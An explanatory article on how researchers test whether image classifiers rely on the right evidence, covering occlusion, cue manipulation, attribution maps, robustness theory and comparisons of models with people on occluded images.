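# Occlusion and spurious-feature tests of whether a vision model relies on the right evidence

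## What relying on the right evidence means for an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture, such as a bird species, a dog breed or a grade of disease on an X-ray. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which engineers train on large sets of labelled pictures by adjusting the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The labels don't show which part of the picture makes an answer right, so a network can reach correct answers from the wrong part. Researchers look for this fault mainly by hiding parts of the picture, adding or changing a detail that should not matter, or mapping the pixels that supposedly drove the answer.

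Knee radiographs make a simple case. Radiologists grade arthritis of the knee from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren and Lawrence scale, mostly by how far the joint space has narrowed and whether bone spurs have grown. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, describe a hypothetical engineer who receives a finished network that a hospital is about to put into use. The network detects arthritis from a hospital tag on the radiograph, and she does not know this. (They also trained real networks with the same defect, by tying a tag to grade 2.)

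Suppose every grade 2 knee in the hospital's archive carries the tag and no other knee does. The usual check is to measure accuracy on held-out images, a random part of the archive not used in training. The tag goes with grade 2 in those images too, so a network that relies only on the tag gets every grade 2 knee right. It may well beat a network that uses the joint, because a printed tag is easier to detect than slight narrowing. Testing on more images from the same archive does not reveal the fault, since the tag matches the grade in those as well. The fault shows only on images where the tag does not match the grade, such as those from a second hospital that prints no tags. *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, a paper on medical image analysis, describes this pattern for text labels on scans, with misleadingly high test results while the labels are present and bad failures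 elsewhere.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons were always in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes could appear anywhere. At least three rules fit the original images equally well: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No test on images with the original layout and sizes can distinguish these rules. The location rule fails on a test set with random locations, and the pixel-counting rule fails on one with random sizes.

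Generalisation is accuracy on images from outside the training set. It is in-distribution if those images come from the same source as the training data and out-of-distribution if they come from a different one. A difference between the two sources is called a distribution shift. Shortcut learning means learning to predict the label from a feature that is sufficient on the training data but is not what the label describes.

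Relying on a shortcut sometimes improves in-distribution accuracy. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks reflect a doctor's judgement, which may rest on information that is not in the photograph, so the network that scores best on that dataset has to use them. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for regression models, which implies that spurious correlations can lower the error on data from the training source.

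In other datasets the object alone determines the label, so a rule based on the object would score as well as the shortcut, but training may still produce a network that uses the shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different networks with about the same held-out accuracy. They found that networks which differed only in their random seed, the arbitrary number that sets the starting values, could learn different shortcuts. Out-of-distribution accuracy is a better check, but *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) points out that a network may do well on a shifted test set by accident and still fail unexpectedly later. For example, the knee network would pass a test on images from a second hospital that happened to print the same tags on the same grades.

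### Correlation in the data and reliance in the model

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, define core features as those that are always part of the object's definition, and spurious features as those that tend to appear alongside the object without being part of it. They give fingers as an example of a spurious feature for the class "band aid". In the knee radiograph, the joint is a core feature and the tag is a spurious one.

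These definitions concern the pictures and their labels. Whether a particular network uses the fingers or the tag is a separate question, and the two are often confused. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, uses "spurious correlation" only for the data and "shortcut" for a model that bases its decisions on such a correlation. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of text classifiers, formalizes the distinction. It counts an attribute a as correlated with a label y if P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y), meaning that the attribute changes the probability of the label in the training data. A trained model may rely on only some of these attributes, so an audit of the dataset can identify only what the model might rely on.

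A classifier turns each picture into a long list of numbers, and a final layer computes the answer from that list. Researchers can often recover a patient's age or racial identity from the list, but *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) argues that this is not sufficient evidence that the final layer uses the information. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* reports that how strongly a model encodes such an attribute is a poor measure of how much the model may use it. Unused information can still matter later, because many medical systems now start from a large pre-trained network. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit for finding shortcuts in medical imaging models, warns that shortcuts in the shared network can spread to every task that engineers build on it.

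Changing one feature while keeping everything else fixed shows whether a model relies on that feature. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) formalizes this idea. Let Z be something that should not affect the prediction, such as the presence of a tag, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had taken the value z. A model f is "counterfactually invariant" if changing Z never changes its prediction, so that f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for every pair of values z and z′. If the equation fails for any pair, the model relies on Z.

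Nobody observes both X(z) and X(z′). The archive holds each knee image either with a tag or without one, so the experimenter has to make the other version. This is easy for a tag, but a feature such as the patient's age is much harder to edit cleanly. Adebayo and colleagues take images that have no tag and that the network does not assign to the tag's class, add the tag, and count how often the network then predicts that class. They treat a network as reliant if this happens in more than 85% of cases and as normal if it happens in fewer than 10%. Reliance is a matter of degree, and a network can fall in the wide range between these thresholds.

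### What makes a feature spurious

Statisticians call a correlation "spurious" when it is not causal but arises by chance or because a third factor drives both variables. Machine learning researchers mostly use the word differently. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 papers and found 12 that used a causal definition. The rest gave other grounds for objecting to a correlation, often more than one in the same paper. In 126 papers the objection was that the correlation does not generalise, in 104 that it is irrelevant to the task, in 80 that it is harmful, and in 53 that a person would not use it.

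The four grounds can lead to different judgments about the same feature. In Bell and Wang's example, the brightness of the night predicts the height of the tide because the moon's phase governs both. The correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is stable, so a model that predicts tides from it would do reasonably well. Human-likeness is a doubtful standard in medicine, where developers may want a system that notices what doctors miss.

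Which evidence is relevant also depends on the task. Bell and Wang discuss a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web images, in which an angler poses with a fish. The label is "tench", the species. Under that label only the fish is relevant and the angler is background, but ImageNet has no label for "angler" or "person", and someone describing the photograph would be unlikely to leave the angler out. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* makes the same point with waterbirds and landbirds. The water behind a bird is spurious if the task is to name the type of bird from its characteristics, but if the task were to classify by habitat, the water would be relevant and the bird's features spurious. No procedure can determine from the pixels alone which features are relevant, and for medical images, as Adebayo and colleagues note, the decision takes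 domain expertise. For example, someone has to know that a hospital tag has no bearing on the state of a joint.

Context also carries real information. A blurred shape on a road is more likely to be a car than the same shape on a lake. Geirhos and colleagues cite evidence that people recognise objects faster in their expected surroundings, though missing surroundings harm people's recognition much less than a network's. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, class a highway behind a car as a spurious cue, which fits the definition above, since a car on a beach is still a car. It seems best to use "spurious" to describe the feature and to judge the reliance separately. A classifier that will work on street scenes can sensibly give the road some weight, but one that labels an empty road "car" gives it too much. Relying on the hospital tag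 can't be justified in this way, because the tag is linked to the grade only by an accident of one archive.

### Three tests and the question each answers

An occlusion test hides a region of an image to check whether the model still gives the same answer. If the knee network still gives the right grade with the joint covered, something other than the joint was enough to produce it. In a milder version, Singla and Feizi added noise to a region instead of covering it, and compared the loss of accuracy for core and spurious regions. For the class "drake", noise in any of the spurious regions reduced a standard network's accuracy by more than 40%, compared with less than 5% for any of the core regions.

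Cue manipulation adds, removes or swaps a suspected cue and checks whether the classifier's answer changes with it, for example by pasting a tag onto an image of a healthy knee. D'Amour and colleagues call such tests contrastive evaluations, because they compare matched versions of one input instead of average scores on two datasets. Generative models have made subtler edits possible. *RoentMod* takes a chest X-ray with no findings and adds the signs of one disease. When its developers ran existing classifiers on the original and edited X-rays, adding one disease also raised the predicted probability of others. Such a comparison isolates one cue only if the edit changes nothing else, and a generator trained on real patients may add signs of a second disease along with the first.

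Occlusion and cue manipulation can give conflicting results for the same network. For example, a network might learn to answer "grade 2" if it detects either the tag or a narrowed joint. If an experimenter covers the tag on a true grade 2 knee, the answer stays the same because the network still detects the narrowed joint. But pasting the tag onto a healthy knee changes the answer to "grade 2". An experimenter who only covered tags would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't rely on them.

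Attribution maps, also known as saliency maps, are a less direct way to check what a classifier relies on. They show which pixels or regions a given explanation method scores as important for an output. Nobody needs to suspect a particular cue in advance, since a person can look at the map of a radiograph and notice a bright spot on the tag. But the map depends on the method's formula, and different formulas measure different things.

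### How attribution methods compute a map

The input gradient is the simplest measure of a pixel's importance. For each pixel, it computes how fast the network's score for a class would change if the pixel became very slightly brighter or darker. The method treats the size of this rate as the pixel's importance. Because the rate describes only tiny changes, a pixel that matters a great deal can still get a low value if the score has already levelled off.

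Integrated gradients is meant to fix this. The method blends a baseline picture, often all black, into the real one in small steps and records the gradient at each step. With F for the class score, x for the picture and b for the baseline, the value for pixel i is (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα. The values add up to the picture's score minus the baseline's, so the map depends on the baseline. With a black baseline, black pixels always get zero.

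Grad-CAM uses a deeper layer of the network, where each channel is a coarse grid of values showing how strongly a learned pattern is present at each location. It weights each channel by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that channel, adds the weighted grids together and sets negative values to zero. It then enlarges the result to the size of the image, giving a smooth map that highlights a region but is too coarse to show fine detail.

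Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, until it is spread over the pixels. Each unit divides its share among the units that fed it, roughly in proportion to what each contributed. Different rules for the division produce different maps.

The remaining methods don't need access to the network's internals. A sliding-patch occlusion map plots how far the class score falls at each position as a grey square moves across the picture. It has the same weakness as the test in the tag-or-joint example. If two cues in different places are each sufficient, covering one at a time may not lower the score.

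LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) divides the picture into patches of similar colour and texture and makes many copies with random patches hidden. It runs the network on every copy, then fits a linear formula that predicts the network's score based on which patches are visible, giving more weight to copies close to the original. LIME uses each patch's coefficient as its measure of importance.

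SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) applies a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, with regions of the picture as the players. A region's value is the change in the score when it is added to the visible regions, averaged over every order in which the regions could appear. With n regions there are 2ⁿ possible sets, so in practice programs sample some of them or use approximations.

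### Hiding a patch in two kinds of network

LIME, the sliding patch, most uses of SHAP on images and the occlusion test itself all require removing part of an image. How this can be done depends on the network's design. A convolutional network slides small filters over a grid of pixels, and every position in the grid must hold a number, so the experimenter can't delete pixels, only overwrite them with black, grey, a blur or something else. The filters then process the replacement like any other image content, including the sharp edges of a black square. A wrong answer may therefore be caused by the square rather than by the loss of what it covered, an error known as missingness bias.

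A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches, commonly 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that includes information about the patch's position. The later layers compare tokens and accept any number of them. An experimenter can therefore delete the tokens for the hospital tag and run the network on the rest, without filling the gap with other pixels.

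## When theory says a model should survive missing features

An occlusion test needs a standard for judging its result. If covering part of each photograph lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 80%, the drop could be a sign of a fault, or it could be exactly what a good model should show. *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) expressed a common intuition that image classification "should in principle be robust to pixel deletion". A stronger claim would connect this robustness to generalisation, by holding that learning what birds look like lets a model both do well on new photographs and cope when part of the bird is missing.

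How a model should respond to missing features depends on whether the remaining ones still determine the label. Learning theory has a theorem that an algorithm generalises if and only if it is robust in a certain sense, but that kind of robustness has little to do with hidden features.

### A model with three core cues

In an invented example, a model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, which are equally common. It uses the feet, bill and plumage as core cues, and each cue points to the right class in 80% of photographs. The errors are independent within each class, so the bill is no more likely to mislead when the feet do. The model picks the class that most of the cues point to.

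A model that takes the majority vote of three cues, each right 80% of the time with independent errors, is right when at least two cues are right. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the model's accuracy is 89.6%.

Now suppose an experimenter hides the feet in every photograph. The bill and the plumage both point to the right class in 64% of cases, both point to the wrong class in 4%, and disagree in 32%. When they disagree, the model picks a class at random and is right half the time. Its accuracy is 64% + 16% = 80%. This model uses only the right evidence and is as accurate on new photographs as on old ones, but hiding one cue lowers its accuracy by almost ten percentage points.

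### What robustness means in learning theory

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, define robustness for a learning algorithm, meaning a procedure that turns a training set into a classifier f. Let Z be the set of all possible labelled images, and let l(f, z) be the loss, a number that measures how badly f does on the labelled image z. The algorithm is (K, ε)-robust if someone can divide Z into K separate cells, without looking at the training set, such that

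|l(f, s) − l(f, z)| ≤ ε

for every training example s and every z in the same cell as s. In other words, f does about as well on a new image as on any training image that shares its cell.

Their first main theorem turns this into a guarantee. Suppose the n training examples are independent draws from one distribution, and the loss always lies between 0 and M. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss on new draws from that distribution differs from the average training loss by at most

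ε + M√((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n).

The ε term bounds how much the loss on a new image can differ from the loss on a training image in the same cell. The square-root term limits the total effect of differences between each cell's share of the training images and its true probability. That term grows with the number of cells and shrinks with the amount of training data.

The bird model has three cues with two possible values each, which gives eight patterns, and the two labels split these into sixteen cells. The model gives the same answer to every photograph with the same pattern, so the loss is constant within a cell and ε is zero. With 10,000 training photographs, a loss of 1 for each mistake and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.053. This means that, with at least 95% probability, the model's accuracy on new photographs will be within 5.3 percentage points of its training accuracy. The calculation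 doesn't depend on what the cues are, so a model that votes on water, reeds and a jetty instead of feet, bill and plumage has the same guarantee.

Xu and Mannor prove that an algorithm generalises if and only if it is "weakly robust", which is a looser condition. They count an algorithm as generalising if, as the training set grows, its expected loss on new examples does not exceed its average training loss in the limit. This doesn't require doing well on new images, since a classifier that is right half the time on both training images and new ones also qualifies. An algorithm is weakly robust if there are collections Dₙ of possible test sets of size n with two properties. The probability that a random test set belongs to Dₙ approaches 1 as n grows, and even the worst test set in Dₙ has an average loss no higher than the training loss in the limit.

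(A survey by Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues (2018), *Generalization Error in Deep Learning*, treats weak robustness as the same thing as "pseudo-robustness", in which the cell condition holds for only some of the training examples. Xu and Mannor keep the two apart, and their equivalence is only for weak robustness.)

### Why the theorems do not cover occluded images

These results concern only the distribution that supplied the training images. If that distribution contains no photographs with grey squares on them, a test set of such photographs has probability zero. The collections Dₙ can leave out all such test sets and still satisfy the definition. An algorithm can therefore be weakly robust, and generalise, while its classifier fails on every occluded photograph.

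The cell version has the same gap, because occluded photographs can be put in cells of their own. No training example falls in those cells, so the condition on the loss does not apply there. The cells also have probability zero, so mistakes in them do not affect the expected loss. If each occluded photograph had to share a cell with its original, an algorithm that met the condition with a small ε would survive occlusion by definition. But generalisation does not imply this stricter condition, since the three-cue model generalises and its answers still change when the feet disappear.

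Xu and Mannor show that neural networks are robust in their sense by grouping nearby images into cells. For a network with d layers, they bound the change in loss by αᵈβᵈγ, where γ is the largest difference in any one pixel, α limits the total weight of the connections into a unit, and β limits how steeply a unit responds. A grey square can change pixels by a large fraction of their full range, so γ can be large and the guarantee weak. The number of cells is also a problem, since dividing each pixel of a 28 by 28 image into just "dark" and "light" gives 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶, too many for any training set to make the bound informative. Jakubovitz and colleagues describe a later bound for deep networks, derived from the same theory, as rather loose because it grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension of the data.

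A more recent theory comes closer to how networks work but still concerns small changes. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2020) splits the gap between training loss and expected loss into two parts. One measures how well the training examples represent the whole distribution, and the other measures how much the loss changes when the network's internal features shift slightly. The link to generalisation holds where labels are locally constant, meaning a slight shift does not change the correct answer. Covering a bird's feet and bill is more than a slight shift, and if enough of the bird is covered, the correct answer may be impossible to know.

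### The best possible answer with part of the image hidden

A better standard comes from asking what an ideal observer would answer. Let X be the complete image, S the set of visible positions, and x_S what is visible there. Let p(y | x) be the probability of label y given the complete image x. The ideal answer for the incomplete image is

p(y | x_S) = E[p(y | X) | X_S = x_S].

The right-hand side averages over all complete images that match the visible part, weighting each by how likely it is. *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values*, a 2019 statistical study, likewise treats the expected label given the incomplete data as the best possible prediction.

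The formula is valid only if the choice of what to hide does not depend on the label. If someone covers the feet of waterbirds but not landbirds, the cover itself reveals the class, and an ideal observer would use it.

In the bird example, suppose the feet are out of sight and both the bill and the plumage point to "waterbird". There is a 76.5% chance that the feet would also point to "waterbird", in which case the complete photograph would make "waterbird" 98.5% likely. If the feet disagreed, the complete photograph would make it 80% likely. The weighted average of these two probabilities is 0.765 × 0.985 + 0.235 × 0.80, or about 94.1%. If the bill and the plumage disagree, the same calculation gives 50%.

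An ideal observer chooses the most probable label, so its accuracy is the average of the highest value of p(y | x_S), where x_S is the visible part of the image. Hiding part of the image can't increase this accuracy, because an observer with the complete image could ignore that part. Accuracy stays the same only if the best guess from the visible part would still be a best guess whatever the hidden part contained, so if the complete image determines the label with certainty, the visible part must too. Otherwise the ideal observer's accuracy should fall, and a corresponding drop in a model's accuracy is not a flaw.

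This also sets an upper limit on accuracy. With the feet, bill and plumage all hidden, a model that uses only those cues has to guess, and will be right 50% of the time. A model that still reaches 70% must be using something else in the photograph. High accuracy on heavily occluded images can therefore be a sign that a model relies on the wrong evidence.

A hidden cue can also carry information even when hiding it leaves accuracy unchanged. Hiding the bill as well as the feet leaves only the plumage, which is right 80% of the time, so accuracy stays at 80%. The bill can only agree with the plumage or produce a tie, and neither improves the guess. But it does affect confidence, since two cues that agree justify 94.1% and one alone justifies 80%. An experimenter would see this difference by recording the model's probabilities as well as its accuracy.

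Real classifiers don't compute the ideal average. Most train on complete images and receive some replacement for the missing pixels at test time. *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (2021) proves that almost any rule for filling in missing values can lead to ideal predictions, even when the missingness depends on the hidden values. *Simple Imputation Rules for Prediction with Missing Data* (2021) shows that this requires the predictor to distinguish filled-in values from observed ones. Both results are about predictors trained on enough filled-in data to learn what the filling means, and an ordinary image classifier has had no such training.

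Suppose the bird model takes a black patch where the feet should be as evidence for "landbird". It then classifies a waterbird correctly only if the bill and the plumage both indicate "waterbird", which happens 64% of the time. It classifies a landbird correctly if at least one of them indicates "landbird", which happens 96% of the time. The overall accuracy is still 80%, the same as with random tie-breaking, but nearly all the errors are now on waterbirds.

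### Hiding a cue and reversing it

A model that ignores the bird and uses only the water behind it is right on 95% of ordinary photographs, because the background matches the label that often. The three-cue model, which uses only core cues, is right on 89.6%. With the water hidden, the background model can only guess, and its accuracy falls to 50%. If the experimenter reverses the cue, so that water appears behind landbirds as often as it used to appear behind waterbirds, its accuracy falls to 5%. Here the occlusion test correctly reveals a strong dependence on the background.

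But a model can also rely on several spurious cues. Suppose it votes on water, reeds and a jetty, each right 80% of the time with independent errors. As with the feet, bill and plumage, the model reaches 89.6% on complete photographs and 80% with one cue hidden, so this test can't distinguish it from a model that relies on the bird itself. After a reversal, each cue is right only 20% of the time, and the majority is right with probability 0.2³ + 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 10.4%.

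The opposite mistake is also possible. A model might rely on a single core cue, such as a bill shape that predicts the class correctly 95% of the time. When the bill is hidden, the model's accuracy falls to 50%, just as it does for the model that relies on water.

| What the model uses | Unaltered photographs | One of its cues hidden | Spurious cues reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three core cues, each 80% reliable | 89.6% | 80% | 89.6% |
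| One core cue, 95% reliable | 95% | 50% | 95% |
| Three spurious cues, each 80% reliable | 89.6% | 80% | 10.4% |
| One spurious cue, 95% reliable | 95% | 50% | 5% |

Passing an occlusion test is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for using the right evidence. The middle columns depend on how many cues the model has and how reliable they are, and only the last column depends on whether the cues belong to the bird. So experimenters also plant and reverse cues, which requires knowing or guessing the spurious cue. An occlusion test can give similar information if the experimenter compares known core and spurious regions, as Singla and Feizi did by adding noise.

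Real backgrounds are probably more redundant than the example, since water often stretches across the whole photograph. Hiding a small patch in a random place is therefore a poor test of whether a model relies on the background. Curves that plot accuracy against the share of the image hidden need the same caution.

### Training with deleted features

Globerson and Roweis train classifiers to cope with missing features, such as dead pixels in a camera or a telltale word that spam messages stop using. Their method, FDROP, treats training as a game against an opponent who can zero out as many as K features in each training example. The goal is to find the classifier with the lowest loss under the most damaging deletions.

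For a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature xⱼ by a weight wⱼ and adds up the results, the worst deletions are easy to find. With labels coded as y = 1 or y = −1, the opponent removes the K features with the largest values of y·wⱼ·xⱼ, the ones that contribute most to the right answer. Globerson and Roweis show that finding the best weights is then a quadratic programme, a standard type of problem that computers can solve efficiently.

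One experiment compared FDROP with a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, at telling apart pairs of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Both were trained on 50 complete images of each digit, then tested on images from which up to 150 of the 784 pixels were deleted at random. As more pixels were deleted, FDROP's error rate rose more slowly than the support vector machine's. In an artificial dataset with one very informative feature, the support vector machine made more errors the more often that feature was missing, while FDROP's error rate stayed roughly constant.

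The paper's pictures show that by removing 50 well-chosen pixels, the opponent made an eight look like a five and a nine look like a seven. The remaining pixels may no longer determine the original label, so it isn't clear that a good classifier should keep its answer, as the paper's starting principle would require.

In *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014) treated deletions as random rather than chosen by an opponent. Their method minimises the average loss over all the ways random deletion could damage the training examples, as if it were training on infinitely many damaged copies. They assume that the deletions do not affect the label probabilities, and justify this for text by noting that deleting a few words rarely changes a document's topic.

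With squared loss, the effect of the method is visible in a formula. Suppose each feature disappears with probability q, and the surviving ones grow by a factor of 1/(1 − q) to keep the average unchanged. The average loss for one example is then

(Σ wⱼxⱼ − y)² + (q / (1 − q)) Σ wⱼ²xⱼ².

The first part is the ordinary loss, and the second is a penalty on large individual contributions. If three features each have the value 1 and their weights must add up to 1, the sum in the penalty is 1 when one feature has all the weight and 1/3 when the weight is spread evenly. Training with deletion therefore favours models that rely on many features.

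Van der Maaten and colleagues report that their method improved on ordinary training by 40%, 47% and 60% for three different loss functions, on MNIST images with half the pixels deleted at random. With logistic loss, it also did better than FDROP at every level of deletion. They attribute this largely to redundancy. The conditions were favourable, since they tuned each classifier on validation images with the same share of missing pixels as the test images. Scattered deletions also leave parts of every pen stroke visible, whereas a solid object in front of a digit can hide a whole stroke.

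Random deletion during training can help with undamaged images too. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it reduced the error of a logistic classifier from 32.5% to 29.4%. (The features here were counts of small visual patterns, not pixels.)

Whether such training leads a model to the right evidence depends on how that evidence is spread over the features. Suppose a training procedure selects either the water cue or the vote of the three core cues. On complete photographs it selects water, which is 95% accurate, against 89.6% for the vote. If an opponent may delete one cue from each photograph, the water model's accuracy drops to 50%. The core model is still right whenever all three cues were right, and half the time when two were, so its accuracy is 51.2% + 19.2% = 70.4%. Training against deletion would now select the core cues, but only because there are three of them.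 If the bill were the single reliable cue and the three weaker ones were water, reeds and a jetty, the same procedure would select the background. In a photograph of a small bird on a large lake, the water takes up far more pixels than the bird, so deletion training could well increase a model's reliance on the water.

### Removing parts of the network instead of the image

Dropout switches off a random fraction of a neural network's internal units at each training step. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, trained small networks on MNIST with 10%, 20% or 30% dropout and then switched off more and more units. The networks lost little training accuracy up to the fraction used in training. Past that point, networks trained on randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster than those trained on the true labels. Morcos and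 colleagues propose that copying the same information to several units can protect a network, and that dropout encourages only as many copies as are needed to withstand the fraction used in training.

Morcos and colleagues asked whether networks that tolerate losing units also generalise better. Networks that learn shuffled labels have to memorise every image, because the labels follow no pattern. On digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, networks trained on partly or fully shuffled labels were more sensitive to losing units than networks trained on true labels. Morcos and colleagues then trained 192 networks on CIFAR-10 with 96 combinations of training settings, and measured each network's tolerance as the area under its curve of accuracy against the number of units removed. The rank correlation between this area and test accuracy was 0.914, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the networks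 in the same order.

A model that tolerates missing features on average can still depend strongly on them for one class. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that some single units matter a lot for the accuracy of particular classes but little for overall accuracy.

Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, removed weights, the numbers on the connections between units, by setting the smallest to zero. They measured how few weights a network could keep without its training loss rising by more than 10%. Across 324 CIFAR-10 networks, those that could lose more of their weights tended to have a smaller gap between training and test error (Kendall's rank correlation τ = 0.65). A measure that takes more computation, based on how far training examples lie from the boundary between classes,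 had a correlation of 0.81.

It is doubtful that tolerance to pruning causes good generalisation. When Kuhn and colleagues varied one training setting at a time, the correlation between the two averaged only 0.22. It was 0.70 when they varied the dropout rate and about zero when they varied the penalty on large weights. Tolerance to pruning also scored low on a statistical test meant to separate causal links from correlations, so they considered a direct causal link less likely.

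These findings do not carry over to occlusion. Removing a unit leaves the image intact, so a network with spare capacity may still find the right answer, whereas covering the bird removes information that no network can recover. Morcos and colleagues also left other distributions to future research. They measured generalisation only on images from the training distribution, and by that measure the knee network that relies on a hospital tag generalises very well.

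Such a network could pass a unit-removal test. Suppose ten of its units detect the tag, and any one of them is enough to produce the answer. An engineer could switch off nine and see no loss of accuracy. Covering the tag on the radiograph would make all ten useless, and pasting the tag onto a healthy knee would activate all ten.

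## Accuracy of models and people on occluded images

Most occlusion experiments hide a growing share of each test image and plot accuracy against that share. Nobody can compute the ideal answer for a half-covered photograph, so researchers compare a model's curve with other models' curves or with people's accuracy.

### Black patches on a grid

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, ran a prominent early occlusion experiment on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They divided each image into a grid of 14 by 14 patches and blacked out some of the 196 patches. In the random condition, they chose the patches at random and averaged five runs. In the foreground condition, they blacked out the patches with the most information about the main object, and in the background condition, those with the least. They located the object using the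 internal activity of another transformer, DINO, rather than outlines drawn by people. The percentages in the foreground and background conditions refer to shares of this information rather than of the image's area, and half of the foreground information may lie in a tenth of the pixels.

With half the patches removed at random, ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, classified 0.1% of images correctly, the same as guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. DeiT-S, a vision transformer of about the same size, classified 70% correctly. The larger DeiT-B reached 37% with 90% of the patches removed. Transformers also did better in the foreground and background conditions.

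DeiT-S classified most of the equally damaged images correctly, so a lack of information can't explain ResNet-50's collapse. The black filling is part of the cause, and so is the network's age. *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing* (Lee, Bargal and colleagues, 2023) cites later work showing that ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022, was much more robust to dropped patches than ResNet-50, though it still fell behind transformers when much of the image was missing.

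Lee and colleagues then replaced patches with pieces of other photographs instead of blacking them out. They compared ConvNeXt with Swin, a transformer of matching size and similar accuracy on intact images. ConvNeXt lost far more accuracy, and the gap widened as the share of replaced patches grew.

As a single solid occluder grows, accuracy tends to hold nearly steady and then fall steeply. For example, *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos*, a 2026 paper on estimating which way an object faces, placed one black rectangle inside the box around each object and enlarged it in steps. Accuracy fell only from 79.8% to 74.8% as coverage rose to 40%, but it was 44.0% at 70% coverage and 20.4% at 80%. On a separate benchmark of occluded images, the same model still reached 63.0% with 60 to 80% occlusion, so difficulty does not depend only on how much of the object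 is hidden.

### How close models come to people

Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion*, argue that a model is robust if its performance degrades no faster than an optimal model's would, and they use people as a stand-in for the optimal model. They cropped objects of 23 classes from video frames and sorted the crops into three levels: nothing hidden, up to half hidden, and more than half hidden. They trained the models only on unoccluded crops. Twenty people each labelled 200 test images by answering increasingly specific questions, starting with broad ones such as whether there was an animal. The researchers excluded the two people who did worst relative to others on the same images.

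People were right on 94.7%, 86.2% and 80.0% of images at the three levels. The best model, a version of Swin, reached 94.0%, 83.7% and 77.2%. With 184 images at each level, the gap at the third level is about five images. Merging similar classes, such as parrots and other birds, left the gap roughly unchanged, so people's unfamiliarity with the categories probably didn't lower their accuracy much. Human accuracy shows only that a certain level is possible, and an ideal observer might do better.

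On the full test set, every model, including both convolutional networks and transformers, lost 29 to 35 percentage points of accuracy when real objects hid more than half of the target. Models that did better under occlusion had usually been more accurate without it. CompositionalNet, which was designed specifically for occluded images, had the lowest accuracy at every level of occlusion.

Kassaw and colleagues also added artificial occluders to the unoccluded crops. The results below are for occluders that hide more than half of the object. ResNeXt is a convolutional network related to ResNet, and CutMix is a training method that pastes parts of one image into another.

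| Model | Nothing hidden | Real objects | Black boxes | Zebra-print boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin (best version) | 89.4% | 59.7% | 78.9% | 75.4% |
| DeiT | 86.2% | 57.4% | 74.8% | 35.9% |
| ViT (an earlier transformer) | 80.0% | 47.7% | 25.8% | 15.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 79.3% | 46.8% | 54.0% | 40.5% |
| ResNeXt | 81.1% | 49.6% | 57.4% | 26.7% |
| ResNeXt with CutMix | 78.5% | 48.0% | 55.6% | 48.4% |

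ViT and ResNet-50 do about equally well when real objects are the occluders, but artificial black boxes lower ViT's accuracy by 54 points and ResNet-50's by only 25. ResNet-50's 54.0% accuracy is far above the 0.1% that Naseer and colleagues measured. Their task had far more classes, and scattered patches break up an image more than one box does.

Most models did worse with real occluders than with boxes. This may be partly because the crops with real occlusion are different pictures, often from crowded scenes. Kassaw and colleagues conclude that artificial occluders are a reasonable substitute for ranking models, because a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the models' rankings under different occluders were random. But that result only shows that the rankings agree more than expected by chance. For example, with up to half the object hidden, ViT ranked eighth of 14 for real occluders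 and last for all five artificial kinds.

### Fences, rain and snow

The near match between Swin and people depends on the occluder being solid. Kassaw and colleagues recruited new groups of five people to compare solid grey boxes with what they call diffuse occluders, such as grids of thin lines. Swin did almost as well as people when boxes covered much of the object, but fell well behind them when the occluders were grids or slanted lines.

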